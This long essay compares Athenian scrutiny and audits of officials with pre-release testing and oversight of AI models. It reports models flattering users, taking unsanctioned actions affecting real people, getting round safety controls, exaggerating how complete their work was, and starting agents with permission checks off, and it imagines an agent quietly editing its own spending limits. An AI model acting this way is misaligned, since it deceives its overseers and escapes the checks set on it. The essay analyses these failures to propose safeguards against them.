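Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. Anthropic became less sure of its tests because of evidence gathered after earlier models had passed them. In the September system card, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, some of which had reached real systems.

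### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Tests of conduct can also fail because nobody has included the right one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

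The company explained itself a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In AI research, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, though in ancient Athens a *sykophantes* was a malicious accuser.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

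Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In a trial, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the testers named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it.

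OpenAI therefore had to weigh users' good response in the trial against a vague unease about the update. It relied on the users' response and launched it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it had the same bias as the training and so could not correct it. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and flattery will then raise its score in a trial that measures how much users like it. The experts' unease was imprecise, but it was the only evidence against the launch that did not depend on users' approval.

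OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to the release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and to announce even small updates, because it had not expected this update to matter much. These changes address the actual mistake, but the same company still decides whether a tester's discomfort justifies a delay.

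OpenAI could undo most of the damage quickly because GPT-4o mainly produced conversation, but restoring an older model does not recover a payment an agent has already sent.

### Ten working days

Outside testers have far less time with a model than its developer does. Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1. METR ran three sets of tasks, but it based its assessment mainly on material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one researcher. One task was a contest in training a small language model quickly. Mythos 5.1 did very well, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it on similar problems.

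METR (2026) again had ten working days for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which used five tasks. It did not try to assess whether the model was aligned, so it gave no second opinion on the model's conduct.

METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. The interval left time to act on the findings, but METR had tested an early snapshot, and a model can change a good deal before it is finished. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a substantial gap between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version.

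METR worked on these models without pay. It drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR said in its September summaries that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in the company's policies. Anthropic checked compliance itself and decided to release the models. Outside testers' findings contributed to both judgements but did not bind the company.

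The arrangement matters most when a result is close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and in September the company said that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. METR then reviewed the question with much more access to internal information. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared four days before the release of Mythos 5.2 and omitted, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He strongly objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

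Although the two measures may not match exactly, an estimate of 1.9 with a range that reaches three leaves a large chance that the true figure is above the line of two. As with the archons, if a mistaken pass would do much more harm than an unnecessary precaution, the company should take the precaution even if it thinks the true figure is probably below the line.

Competition discourages such caution. METR published its summaries on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within five months, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra two days after the one for Mythos 5.1. In the spring Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. A public version followed in less than three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic had added safeguards by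 then, so the speed may reflect real progress, but it left outsiders very little time to find out whether the safeguards worked.

A developer can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, and to widen access later for defensive work.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had regularly tested Anthropic's models before release. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had left AISI out of this testing for the first time. Jones (2026) reported the same in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

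The release came four weeks after AISI published an embarrassing report on Mythos 5, which had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 test runs. The timing is suspicious but does not establish a motive. The episode does show that even a government body's testing can depend on the developer's cooperation. The system card for Mythos 5.2 again includes a separate section on AISI's testing.

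The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025 OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that could carry out tasks for a user. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI used that access to understand how the system was built. It later attacked the released version and found new security vulnerabilities. This testing improved the product, but customers were already using it when CAISI found the flaws.

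The government also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had followed its standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. The testers may have found nothing serious, or they may have thought it was not their place to ask for changes. The public cannot tell which without a published account of what they looked for.

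### In use before release, or without it

Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively for research and engineering in the weeks before its release. The company learned about many of the model's faults this way, including its habit of getting round safety controls. But the model already had authority over real code and systems while Anthropic was still assessing it, whereas an Athenian treasurer took over the goddess's money only after he had passed his scrutiny.

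Some models never reach the public. In the September system card, Anthropic mentions two that it has no plans to release. Anthropic publishes system cards only with releases, so unreleased models do not get one, but it also publishes periodic risk reports on all its models. The August report covered the situation up to 15 July and discussed both models, though Anthropic redacted parts of the public version. Not releasing a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not limit what the model might do with any access it has inside the company.

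The argument about good behaviour under restraint applies most directly of those made against Evandros. A model in a test or under close monitoring has limited room to do harm, so its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it will behave with more freedom. The case for stricter scrutiny of a post held alone also applies, because copies of one model share its faults and cannot be relied on to restrain each other as 500 councillors could. The accuser's answer to the plea about the deadline is stronger here than it was in Athens. The city needed an archon for the new year, whereas a company that rejects a new model can usually keep offering the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. His appeal to Evandros's record under the Thirty fits less well, since a new model has no earlier career, only predecessors whose faults it may not share. He also objected to Thrasybulus, who had helped to remove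 one candidate and then spoke for the next. AI developers have a larger conflict of interest, because they build the model, carry out most of its scrutiny and decide whether to release it.

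## Officials who avoided a full account: Pericles, Nicomachus and Demosthenes

An Athenian who passed his scrutiny still had to account for his conduct when he left office. Pericles had a large sum approved without explaining it. Nicomachus, if his accuser is right, stretched a four-month job to six years, which delayed his final audit. Demosthenes nearly received a gold crown while his accounts were still open.

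### Ten talents "for sundry needs"

In 446 BC the island of Euboea revolted against Athens. While Pericles was there with an army, the young Spartan king Pleistoanax led an invasion of Attica. Pericles hurried back but avoided a battle, and the invaders went home. When he later presented his accounts for the campaign, he entered ten talents as spent "for sundry needs". Plutarch writes in his *Life of Pericles* that the people approved the entry without looking into it. Ten talents came to 60,000 drachmas, and later in the century a skilled workman earned about one drachma a day.

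The Greek phrase means "for what was necessary". Aristophanes joked about it in his comedy *Clouds*, first staged in 423 BC. A young man asks his father what happened to his shoes, and the father replies that, like Pericles, he spent them on what was necessary. An ancient commentator puts Pericles's sum at twenty talents.

Ancient writers explained the missing detail as a bribe. Plutarch states as fact that Pericles secretly paid Cleandridas, the adviser the Spartan authorities had sent with the king, to withdraw the army. He also repeats a claim, made by the philosopher Theophrastus among others, that Pericles sent Sparta ten talents every year to gain time to prepare for war. The commentator on *Clouds* cites the historian Ephorus, who wrote that the Spartans confiscated Cleandridas's property and fined Pleistoanax fifteen talents. The commentator concludes that Pericles kept quiet because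 he did not want to admit where the money had gone.

The evidence for this is thin. The punishments suggest the Spartans suspected a bribe, but they do not show that Athens paid one. Thucydides, who was alive at the time, reports in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated 1914) only that people thought Pleistoanax had taken a bribe. Plutarch wrote more than five centuries after the event. The commentator wrongly calls both Spartans kings, and the two versions disagree about the sum. Pleistoanax may have had a better reason to withdraw, since Athens and Sparta agreed a thirty-year peace soon afterwards. People were bound to connect an unexplained payment with an unexplained retreat in the same year.

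Historians also disagree about which check Pericles passed. Martin Ostwald placed the episode in the Assembly, as a check during his term, because Plutarch says that "the people" approved the accounts. Oranges thinks it was the final audit of 445 BC. She argues that Plutarch describes accounts for a generalship, and that "the people" can mean the citizens sitting as judges in court. She accepts that the story is anecdotal but thinks it may well have a true core. If so, generals in the 440s already had to list their spending in writing, item by item. Here the list revealed a large unexplained sum, but nobody followed it up.

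If Pericles did pay a bribe, he had a good reason not to tell several hundred judges, since the Spartans would soon have heard of it. But a general who had stolen the money could have written the same entry. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have had to hear the explanation in private and check it. The Athenians seem to have relied on Pericles' reputation instead.

The Athenians were less trusting later, at least according to a story about the gold for the great statue of Athena, whose construction Pericles supervised. The politician Dracontides proposed that Pericles hand over his accounts and that the judges vote with ballots taken from an altar. Hagnon amended the proposal so that 1,500 judges would try the case in the ordinary way, whether the accuser called the offence theft, bribery or misconduct. Oranges notes that the auditors could bring the same three charges in a final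 audit. Some historians doubt that this case ever came to court.

### Nicomachus and the laws he copied

In 410 BC, after a short-lived oligarchy called the Four Hundred, the Athenians appointed a board that included Nicomachus to write up the laws of Solon, the early sixth-century lawgiver. Nearly everything known about Nicomachus's work comes from Lysias's *Against Nicomachus* (translated 1930), a supporting speech for the prosecution at his trial in about 399 BC.

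The accuser says that Nicomachus was told to finish in four months but stayed for six years. He allegedly took money every day to insert some laws and erase others, until opponents in court produced contradictory laws and both said they had got them from him. When magistrates fined him and took him to court, he refused to hand over the laws. After the civil war he was appointed again, and the accuser says he spent four years on work that needed thirty days. Other officials gave an account in every prytany, but the accuser claims that Nicomachus was the only man ever to hold office without an audit.

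Oranges doubts much of this. The accuser complains that disaster struck the city before Nicomachus left his first post and faced an audit, and then complains that he went unpunished. Oranges takes this to mean that he did face an audit, in 404 BC, and passed it. The Athenians would hardly have appointed him again if they had caught him selling laws in his first post. She suggests that they had extended his first term a year at a time because the work was long and the war had left the city short of money.

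She also points out that an official could not choose to skip an audit. If Nicomachus passed his routine checks, no trial followed, and an enemy could easily make it look as if he had never faced them. In her view, the trial in 399 was itself his final audit. The title of the speech in the medieval manuscripts supports her, but Hansen thinks Nicomachus was on trial after a denunciation to the Council. Todd rules out an audit because the accuser says there had not been one.

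The more specific complaint concerned the calendar of public sacrifices, which Nicomachus compiled in his second term. Lysias has the accuser argue that Nicomachus added sacrifices costing six talents, so that in the previous year the city could not afford traditional ones costing three. Over two years, according to Lysias, the additions cost the city twelve talents, while the walls were crumbling and the Spartans were demanding repayment of a debt.

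Nicomachus reportedly answered that he had acted out of piety and that anyone who disliked the additions could erase them. Oranges thinks this reply shows that Nicomachus's job required some discretion, because he had to combine old tablets with later inscriptions, follow the Council's guidelines and consider citizens' objections. He probably had much less discretion in his first term, because inscriptions suggest that the Assembly decided what the board should copy. Nicomachus and his accuser had already clashed before the Council, possibly over the same sacrifices. If so, the prosecution was partly a quarrel about how to spend public money.

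No source gives the verdict, but Oranges lists the case as a probable acquittal. The accuser's other arguments add little. He calls Nicomachus the son of a public slave and says the city should sell him as a slave. He is more persuasive on long service, protesting in Lysias's speech that a man could not serve the same board twice as under-clerk, yet the Athenians had left a few men in charge of their laws for years.

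The allegation against Nicomachus, true or not, shows how an official who controls the text of the law can defeat an audit. An auditor compares what an official did with what the law allowed, so an official who keeps the only convenient copy of the law can change the rule, leave his accounts accurate and still pass. The false law also continues to affect other people's cases after he leaves office. The accuser says that men who took bribes to alter the laws "damage the city for all time", while embezzlers had done only passing harm.

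Someone who controls the text of the laws can also change who judges a case. The accuser's example is the trial of Cleophon, a popular politician, shortly before the Thirty came to power. Cleophon's enemies feared an ordinary court would not condemn him to death, so they allegedly persuaded Nicomachus to produce a law that made members of the Council, where they had more support, sit alongside the judges. He produced it on the day of the trial, and Cleophon was executed.

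Carawan observes in *The Case against Nikomachos and the Amnesty* that the accuser brought up this old story to counter a charge that he himself had been an oligarch. That is a reason to be cautious about his version. Nicomachus may have forged the law or found a genuine one at a convenient moment, and Cleophon had no time to find out which.

The restored democracy tried to put the law where everyone could read it. Documents quoted in a speech by Andocides (translated in the online library Perseus) required the city to inscribe approved laws on a wall and forbade magistrates to enforce any law that was not inscribed. Any citizen could also go to the Council and suggest improvements. Scholars disagree about whether the text of the decree that survives in the speech is genuine.

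Public inscriptions made it harder to change a law unnoticed, but they did not ensure that the men who prepared the text had chosen well. Nicomachus had put his additions to the sacrifices on public pillars, so the accuser who disputed them could read them and work out what they cost.

### A crown for Demosthenes

In 337 BC each of the ten tribes elected a commissioner to repair the city walls, and the tribe Pandionis chose Demosthenes. He received ten talents of public money and added 100 minae, or one and two-thirds talents, of his own. He was also in charge of the Theoric Fund, which helped citizens attend festivals. Before he had submitted his accounts for either post, Ctesiphon proposed that the city give him a gold crown and announce the honour in the theatre of Dionysus.

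Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, reports that Aeschines, a political rival of Demosthenes, made a sworn objection in 336 BC, before the Assembly could vote on the proposal. This suspended the proposal until a court had decided whether it was legal. The case did not come to trial until the middle of 330, so the objection alone delayed the crown for six years, before any judge had voted.

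Aeschines said that the law forbade crowning an official who had not yet passed his audit. Oranges suspects that the Athenians added this rule around the middle of the fourth century, because almost all inscriptions recording crowns for officials date from then or later. Without it, the Assembly could praise a man in front of thousands of people, and the auditors and judges would find it awkward to convict him a few weeks later. Around 330, the year of the trial, the Athenians voted a gold crown worth 500 drachmas to Callicratides, who had held a post with the same title as Nicomachus's first one. He was to receive it only once he had passed his audit.

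Aeschines also cited the limits on travel and on disposing of property. An official who had gone abroad could not answer questions, and one who had given away his estate could not pay a tenfold penalty. Unlike the ban on crowns, which protected the people who had to decide the audit, these limits protected the audit itself.

The travel ban was little use against an official already abroad. In about 390 BC the Assembly ordered a group of generals to come home from the Aegean and account for money they had taken from cities there. In another prosecution speech, Lysias alleges that one of them, Ergocles, advised his colleague Thrasybulus to seize Byzantium and keep the fleet. This Thrasybulus, who was not the man who defended Evandros, was killed on the expedition. An Athenian court later condemned Ergocles.

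Demosthenes spoke in Ctesiphon's defence and did not dispute having been an official. He argued that Ctesiphon had proposed crowning him for his gift, not for his work as commissioner. He said that he owed the city an account of its ten talents, but that nobody could audit him for giving away his own money. He cited several earlier decrees in which the Assembly had honoured officials for gifts.

Aeschines read the law as forbidding any crown for a man whose audit was still open, while Demosthenes read it as forbidding only a crown for the man's performance in office. Harris sides with Demosthenes because several inscriptions and the decrees read out in court support his reading. He warns historians not to confuse what an Athenian law said with what a litigant claimed it meant. If only Aeschines' speech had survived, we would probably take his reading as the standard one.

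Demosthenes' reply is therefore strong as a legal argument but weaker as a way of protecting an audit, because his gift went towards the same walls as the public money. Nobody could be sure that he had spent an extra 100 minae without establishing that he had properly spent the ten talents. A crown for the gift therefore assumed in advance that at least part of the account was sound. Ctesiphon also praised Demosthenes for always speaking and acting in the city's best interests, which went well beyond a donation.

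The court acquitted Ctesiphon. Athenian judges voted without giving reasons, so the verdict does not show that they accepted this argument about the law. Many may have been voting on Demosthenes' long opposition to Macedon, whose king had defeated Athens in 338. By the time of the trial, Demosthenes could also say that he had undergone his audit, so a crown could no longer influence it.

Hansen thought the city could not crown Demosthenes even after an acquittal, because proposals from the Council lapsed after a year. Harris argues that this limit applied only to decrees already in force, not to a proposal still waiting for the Assembly's vote. Both speakers at the trial certainly expected the crown to follow an acquittal.

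### The same gaps with AI agents

A company that gives an AI agent an open-ended job can still force a regular review by issuing passwords and permissions that expire after, say, six months. This works only if somebody checks the agent's record before renewing them. If Oranges is right about the yearly extensions, Nicomachus's first term also had regular end dates, but the Athenians kept postponing them.

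An agent's term can also end unnoticed, when the developer replaces the model behind it. The agent keeps its name, account and permissions but may behave quite differently, as ChatGPT did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. An audit of the whole year could easily miss the change. Suppose an agent handles the same number of invoices every month. For eleven months it gets one in 1,000 wrong, then a new model gets one in 50 wrong. The error rate for the year is about one in 390, which might pass, although the new model's error rate is nearly eight times that. The deployer should record which version took each action and close the accounts at every change of model, as an outgoing Athenian board did when it handed over its money.

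An agent with broad access to a computer system may be able to alter its own records. Software can make such changes detectable. For each new entry in the log, the system computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes its hash and every hash after it. If someone outside the agent's reach keeps a copy of the latest hash, an auditor can recompute all the hashes and check whether the last one matches the copy.

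This protects an entry only after the agent has written it. An agent can still record a payment as "operational needs", much as Pericles did, and the intact log won't explain what the money was for. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes exaggerated how complete its work was, so an agent's own summary is a poor basis for an audit. The auditor should compare it with records that the agent did not write, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. If a payment has to stay confidential, an auditor from outside the company can examine the reason in private, though the public still has to trust the auditor. METR did something similar in October, when it reviewed internal evidence that Anthropic did not want published.

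The rules need the same protection as the records. A company usually sets limits on its agent through written instructions and permission settings. If the agent can edit these, it can remove a spending limit, make a purchase and then restore the limit. An auditor who reads only the current settings will see that the purchase broke the rule, but not that the agent had changed the rule. If the agent never restores the limit, the purchase will appear to be allowed. The danger is plausible, since Mythos 5.1 has, on very rare occasions, started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The deployer should let the agent read the rules but not change them, and should save every dated version so that an auditor can judge each action by the rules in force at the time.

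Before an AI agent is audited, its deployer can delete the logs and its developer can withdraw the model. Either step may prevent an auditor from finding out why something went wrong. The nearest equivalent to the Athenian limits on officials awaiting audit would be a contract that requires both companies to keep the logs, the settings and a working copy of the model until the audit is over. A deployer that expects claims could also set money aside.

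Companies and governments may also reward an agent with wider permissions before anyone has reviewed its work. Albania may be about to do this with Diella, which has so far helped citizens find documents. Even excellent work there is little evidence that it can judge a tender. Demosthenes could fairly ask for thanks for his gift while his accounts were open, but he was not asking for control of another fund. Before letting Diella supervise any tenders, the government could publish a review of Diella's work so far and test it separately on the new task.

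## The audit of Aeschines, 346 to 343 BC

Aeschines had served as an ambassador to Philip II, king of Macedon. At his final audit, thirteen years before the trial over Demosthenes' crown, Demosthenes accused him of taking bribes from Philip to mislead the Athenians. Unusually, the main speeches from both sides survive: Demosthenes' *On the False Embassy* (translated 1926) for the prosecution and Aeschines' *On the Embassy* (translated 1919) for the defence. Neither is a transcript. Aeschines complains that Demosthenes compared him to a Sicilian tyrant, but the comparison is missing from Demosthenes' text, so Demosthenes probably revised it after the trial.

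### Two embassies to Philip

Early in 346 BC the Athenians sent ten ambassadors, including Aeschines, Demosthenes and a politician called Philocrates, to discuss peace with Philip. In the spring the Assembly approved a peace and an alliance on Philocrates' terms. It then sent the same men back to receive the oaths of Philip and his allies. The audit concerned this second embassy.

The peace did not protect Phocis, a region of central Greece allied with Athens. Its leaders had seized the sanctuary of Apollo at Delphi, spent its treasure on mercenaries and fought Thebes for ten years. The Phocians controlled Thermopylae, the pass an army from the north needed to reach Athens. The Athenians had failed to persuade Philip's envoys to include Phocis in the treaty, and hoped their own ambassadors would do better with Philip himself.

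Both speakers gave dates, and counting from the day of the peace vote makes them easier to compare.

| Days after the vote | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Philip takes Hieron Oros, a fort in Thrace, and the Thracian king Cersobleptes loses his kingdom | Aeschines, from a general's letter |
| About 14 | The Council orders the ambassadors to leave | Aeschines, from the decree |
| About 83 | The ambassadors return, with Philip already at Thermopylae | Demosthenes |
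| About 86 | Aeschines addresses the Assembly | Demosthenes |
| About 93 | The Phocians surrender | Demosthenes |
| About 97 | The news reaches Athens | Demosthenes |

Demosthenes accused his colleagues of wasting time on purpose. He said they took 23 days to reach Macedonia and then waited at Pella, the capital, until Philip came back from Thrace, 50 days in all. He claimed that Philip used those weeks to capture the Thracian forts, including Hieron Oros, and that a quick voyage would have saved Cersobleptes.

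Aeschines answered the last point from the public archives. Hieron Oros had fallen more than a week before the Council told the ambassadors to leave, so they could not have saved it by hurrying. This is the clearest success in his defence, and he could show it because Athens kept dated decrees. It does not explain why the ambassadors travelled slowly, or why, as Demosthenes alleged, they took the oaths of Philip's allies at an inn while his army was marching south, when their instructions were to swear in the magistrates of each city.

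### A week in the summer of 346

When the ambassadors returned, Demosthenes warned the Council not to rely on Philip's assurances. By his account, he convinced the Council, and it withheld the vote of thanks and public dinner that it had never before refused to ambassadors. The Assembly met three days later, and Aeschines spoke first.

According to Demosthenes, Aeschines announced that he had won Philip over completely and that the Athenians would hear within two or three days that Thebes was under siege. He said Philip would restore Thespiae and Plataea, two towns hostile to Thebes, and make the Thebans repay Apollo's treasure. He also hinted that Athens would recover the border district of Oropus. When Demosthenes tried to reply, Aeschines and Philocrates stood on either side of him and heckled. The crowd laughed when Philocrates said it was no wonder he and Demosthenes disagreed, since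 Demosthenes drank water and he drank wine.

Nobody read out the Council's resolution, but a clerk read out a letter from Philip, which contained none of the promises that Aeschines had just described. Philip took the blame for the ambassadors' delays. Demosthenes pointed out that the Athenians could never put Philip on trial for them, and alleged that Aeschines had written the letter himself. Whoever wrote the letter, it was a warning to the Assembly, because it contained nothing about Philip's supposed plan to attack Thebes for Athens' benefit.

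The Assembly then passed a decree that extended the alliance to Philip's descendants and threatened to send troops against the Phocians unless they gave up the temple. Phocian envoys in Athens sent word home. According to Demosthenes, some Phocians now believed that Philip was coming to protect them, while others gave up hope of Athenian help. The Phocians surrendered a week after Aeschines' speech. (Elsewhere Demosthenes says five days, which does not fit his own dates.) Their enemies pulled down their city walls and scattered the people among villages. Demosthenes later travelled to Delphi and saw levelled houses and a countryside with no young men.

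A final audit could punish someone for this, but it could not rebuild the Phocian cities or take Thermopylae back from Philip. Demosthenes argued that lost time hurts a democracy more than a monarchy. A king gives an order, whereas in Athens the Council had to draft a resolution, the Assembly had to meet on a lawful date and debate it, and the citizens then had to find the money. If an AI agent wipes the only copy of a company's records, its auditors can likewise assign blame but cannot restore the records. Reading the Council's resolution aloud before anyone voted would have been an easier safeguard in 346.

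### How Aeschines removed an accuser

Demosthenes began the case with Timarchus, an experienced politician who, as a member of the Council, had proposed the death penalty for anyone who supplied Philip with arms. Before the audit came to trial, Aeschines took Timarchus to court, and his speech for the prosecution survives as *Against Timarchus* (346 BC).

He used the scrutiny of speakers. Any qualified citizen could demand it for a man who addressed the Assembly, and a court then decided whether he had lost the right to do so. Binghamton University's *Aeschines Against Timarchus* condenses the law to four grounds, to which Aeschines' paraphrase adds some detail:

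- mistreating his parents, by beating them or by failing to feed or house them
- failing to do his military service, or throwing away his shield in battle
- having prostituted himself
- squandering his inheritance

Aeschines defended these rules by arguing that a man's private conduct predicted his conduct in public life. He said that a man who had ruined his own household would handle the city's affairs in the same way, and that one who had sold his body would sell the public interest too.

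Aeschines accused Timarchus on the last two grounds, and his evidence was much stronger for the inheritance than for the prostitution. For the inheritance, he named properties and buyers, and called a man who had repaid a debt to Timarchus's estate. He remarked that these witnesses risked nothing by telling the truth. He had almost no direct testimony about the prostitution, because the law also punished the client and a witness who described the act would have incriminated himself. Aeschines relied on Timarchus's reputation for this charge. He reminded the judges how the Assembly used to snigger at double meanings whenever Timarchus talked about repairing walls and towers, and told them to trust what they already knew.

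Demosthenes, who helped with the defence, proposed a better test. Athens taxed prostitutes, and the collectors knew exactly who owed the tax, so Demosthenes said Aeschines should produce the collector who had taken money from Timarchus. Aeschines replied that a decent man would deny the whole charge and not quibble about receipts. This did not answer the request for evidence, but the court convicted Timarchus anyway, and he was still excluded from public life in 343.

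Aeschines hardly hid his motive. He told the judges that private enmities often correct public abuses, and he called Timarchus's case against him blackmail. Demosthenes observed that Timarchus had been speaking in public for years before Aeschines took offence. Aeschines also added to his summary of the law a rule that men like Timarchus could not prosecute former ambassadors. This suited his own position as a former ambassador. The rule does not appear in the text of the law preserved in his speech, though that text may be a later insertion.

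Aeschines also alleged that Timarchus, one of the men demanding an honest audit, had served for a year as an auditor himself, taking bribes from dishonest officials and blackmailing honest ones. Aeschines called no witness to support this.

Even if everything Aeschines said about Timarchus was accurate, it did not make Aeschines's own report to the Assembly more truthful. But Athens had no public prosecutor to take over when a volunteer accuser dropped out, and an accuser's conviction for disgraceful conduct cast doubt on the charge he had brought. The audit went ahead because there was a second accuser. Demosthenes says that Aeschines kept threatening the other accusers. The nearest parallel in AI is an outside tester whose access depends on the developer it criticises, as AISI's did with Mythos 5.1.

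### Which embassy had been audited

Demosthenes describes a further attempt to stop the case. He had served on two embassies and wanted to give an account of each. He says Aeschines went to the auditors with a crowd of witnesses and forbade them to summon Demosthenes, because he had already passed his audit and owed nothing more. Demosthenes thought the reason was obvious, since nobody had found fault with the first embassy. If he appeared again to account for the second, Aeschines would have to do so as well.

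Aeschines' argument was weak, since an audit of the first embassy could not cover what the ambassadors did on the second. Demosthenes called witnesses to the incident, and Aeschines does not answer it in his published speech. But Demosthenes went too far in saying that it proved Aeschines guilty, because an innocent man might also prefer not to give a determined enemy another chance to speak against him.

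The trial took place in 343, three years after the events. Demosthenes blamed the delay on Aeschines' evasions and worried that the judges had forgotten what happened or come to accept it. The delay may also have hurt the defence. By then the judges had watched Philip establish himself in Euboea and threaten Megara, and it was hard for them to ignore this when deciding what an ambassador should have foreseen in 346.

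### Evidence of a bribe

Demosthenes told the judges to examine an ambassador's reports, his advice, his obedience to instructions, his use of time, and whether he had taken money. They could settle much of this from decrees, dates and their own memories, but bribery was harder to prove. Demosthenes named nobody who saw Aeschines take money from Philip. He expected Aeschines to ask for such a witness and prepared the reply, "Facts, Aeschines, the most credible of all witnesses."

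One of those facts was the behaviour of Philocrates, who had admitted taking money, spent it openly on houses and timber, and fled when another politician impeached him. At the impeachment, Demosthenes had invited any ambassador who disapproved of Philocrates to say so, and Aeschines stayed silent. Demosthenes also said that Aeschines drew half a talent in rent from land in the territory of Athens' ruined allies, and called witnesses from Olynthus, a city Philip had captured. Their testimony, potentially the most damaging evidence in the case, is lost, and Aeschines does not deal with it in his published reply.

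Demosthenes then argued by elimination. If Aeschines had not sold himself, Philip had either made him explicit promises or taken him in with charm. Either way, Aeschines ought to hate Philip for ruining his reputation. Instead he had attended Philip's victory banquet and spoken in favour of giving Philip a place on the council that governed Delphi.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. A man who has been fooled in public may keep quiet from embarrassment, or because he still thinks peace with Philip is better than war. Aeschines could also reply that he was one of at least 200 guests at the banquet.

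The fall of Phocis was also weak evidence of bribery, because it could easily have happened without a bribe. Suppose a judge initially thinks Aeschines is equally likely to be corrupt or honest. He believes Phocis had a 90% chance of falling if Philip had bribed Aeschines, and a 60% chance if Philip had not. Once Phocis has fallen, the judge should raise the probability of a bribe from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The increase is small even though the disaster was enormous, because it depends on how much more likely the disaster was if Aeschines was corrupt, not on how much harm it did.

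One of Demosthenes' own precedents supports this point. He said that Callias had negotiated the most honourable peace in Athenian history, but the Athenians still fined him fifty talents because he was said to have taken bribes. Oranges dates that audit to 464 BC, and Callias is the only other ambassador among the main entries in her catalogue. Since the Athenians judged Callias's honesty separately from the quality of his treaty, a bad treaty could not prove that Aeschines was corrupt.

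Demosthenes also tied his stronger charges to his weakest by inviting the judges to acquit unless he proved all five. He said that he himself would forgive Aeschines if the cause turned out to be stupidity, though he added that ignorance is a poor excuse in a man who volunteers for public business. A judge who thought the report misleading but the bribe unproven could therefore take Demosthenes at his word and vote for acquittal. When an AI agent reports a task as finished and it later turns out to have failed, its auditors likewise need a record of what the agent had seen when it wrote the report, because they cannot tell from the failure alone whether the agent was deceptive or mistaken.

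### What Aeschines said in reply

Aeschines denied that he had promised anything and said Demosthenes had misrepresented his report as a guarantee. He said he had told the Assembly what he had urged on Philip, namely that Thebes should belong to Boeotia and not Boeotia to Thebes, and had passed on a remark about Euboea from a man of Chalcis.

The distinction is real, since an ambassador can vouch for what he said to a king but not for what the king will do. Nobody could check it, however, because the Athenians filed their decrees but kept no record of speeches in the Assembly. The most important question in the trial therefore depended on what the judges remembered after three years.

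Aeschines had a stronger argument when he said that many others had misjudged Philip. The Spartans had joined in negotiations against Thebes, members of Philip's own circle talked of restoring the Boeotian towns, and the Thebans were alarmed enough to call out their reserves. Philip had even written to ask the Athenians to send their army to join him. Aeschines said they stayed at home because politicians on Demosthenes' side warned that Philip would take the soldiers hostage. Demosthenes replied that Philip had sent the invitation only when it was too late to matter.

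Aeschines argued that Phocis had largely destroyed itself. Its rulers had run out of stolen treasure, and their unpaid mercenaries had mutinied. Before the peace, Phocian envoys had offered Athens three posts guarding the road to Thermopylae, and the Athenians had voted to send fifty warships. The Phocian commander Phalaecus then refused to hand over the posts and arrested his own envoys. Aeschines supported this account with witnesses and a letter from an Athenian general.

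Demosthenes replied effectively that all of that happened before Aeschines addressed the Assembly. Aeschines already knew about it when he gave his assurances, so it could not explain why they proved false. The history of Phocis suggests that Athens might well have failed to save it, but it does not help show whether Aeschines described Philip's intentions honestly.

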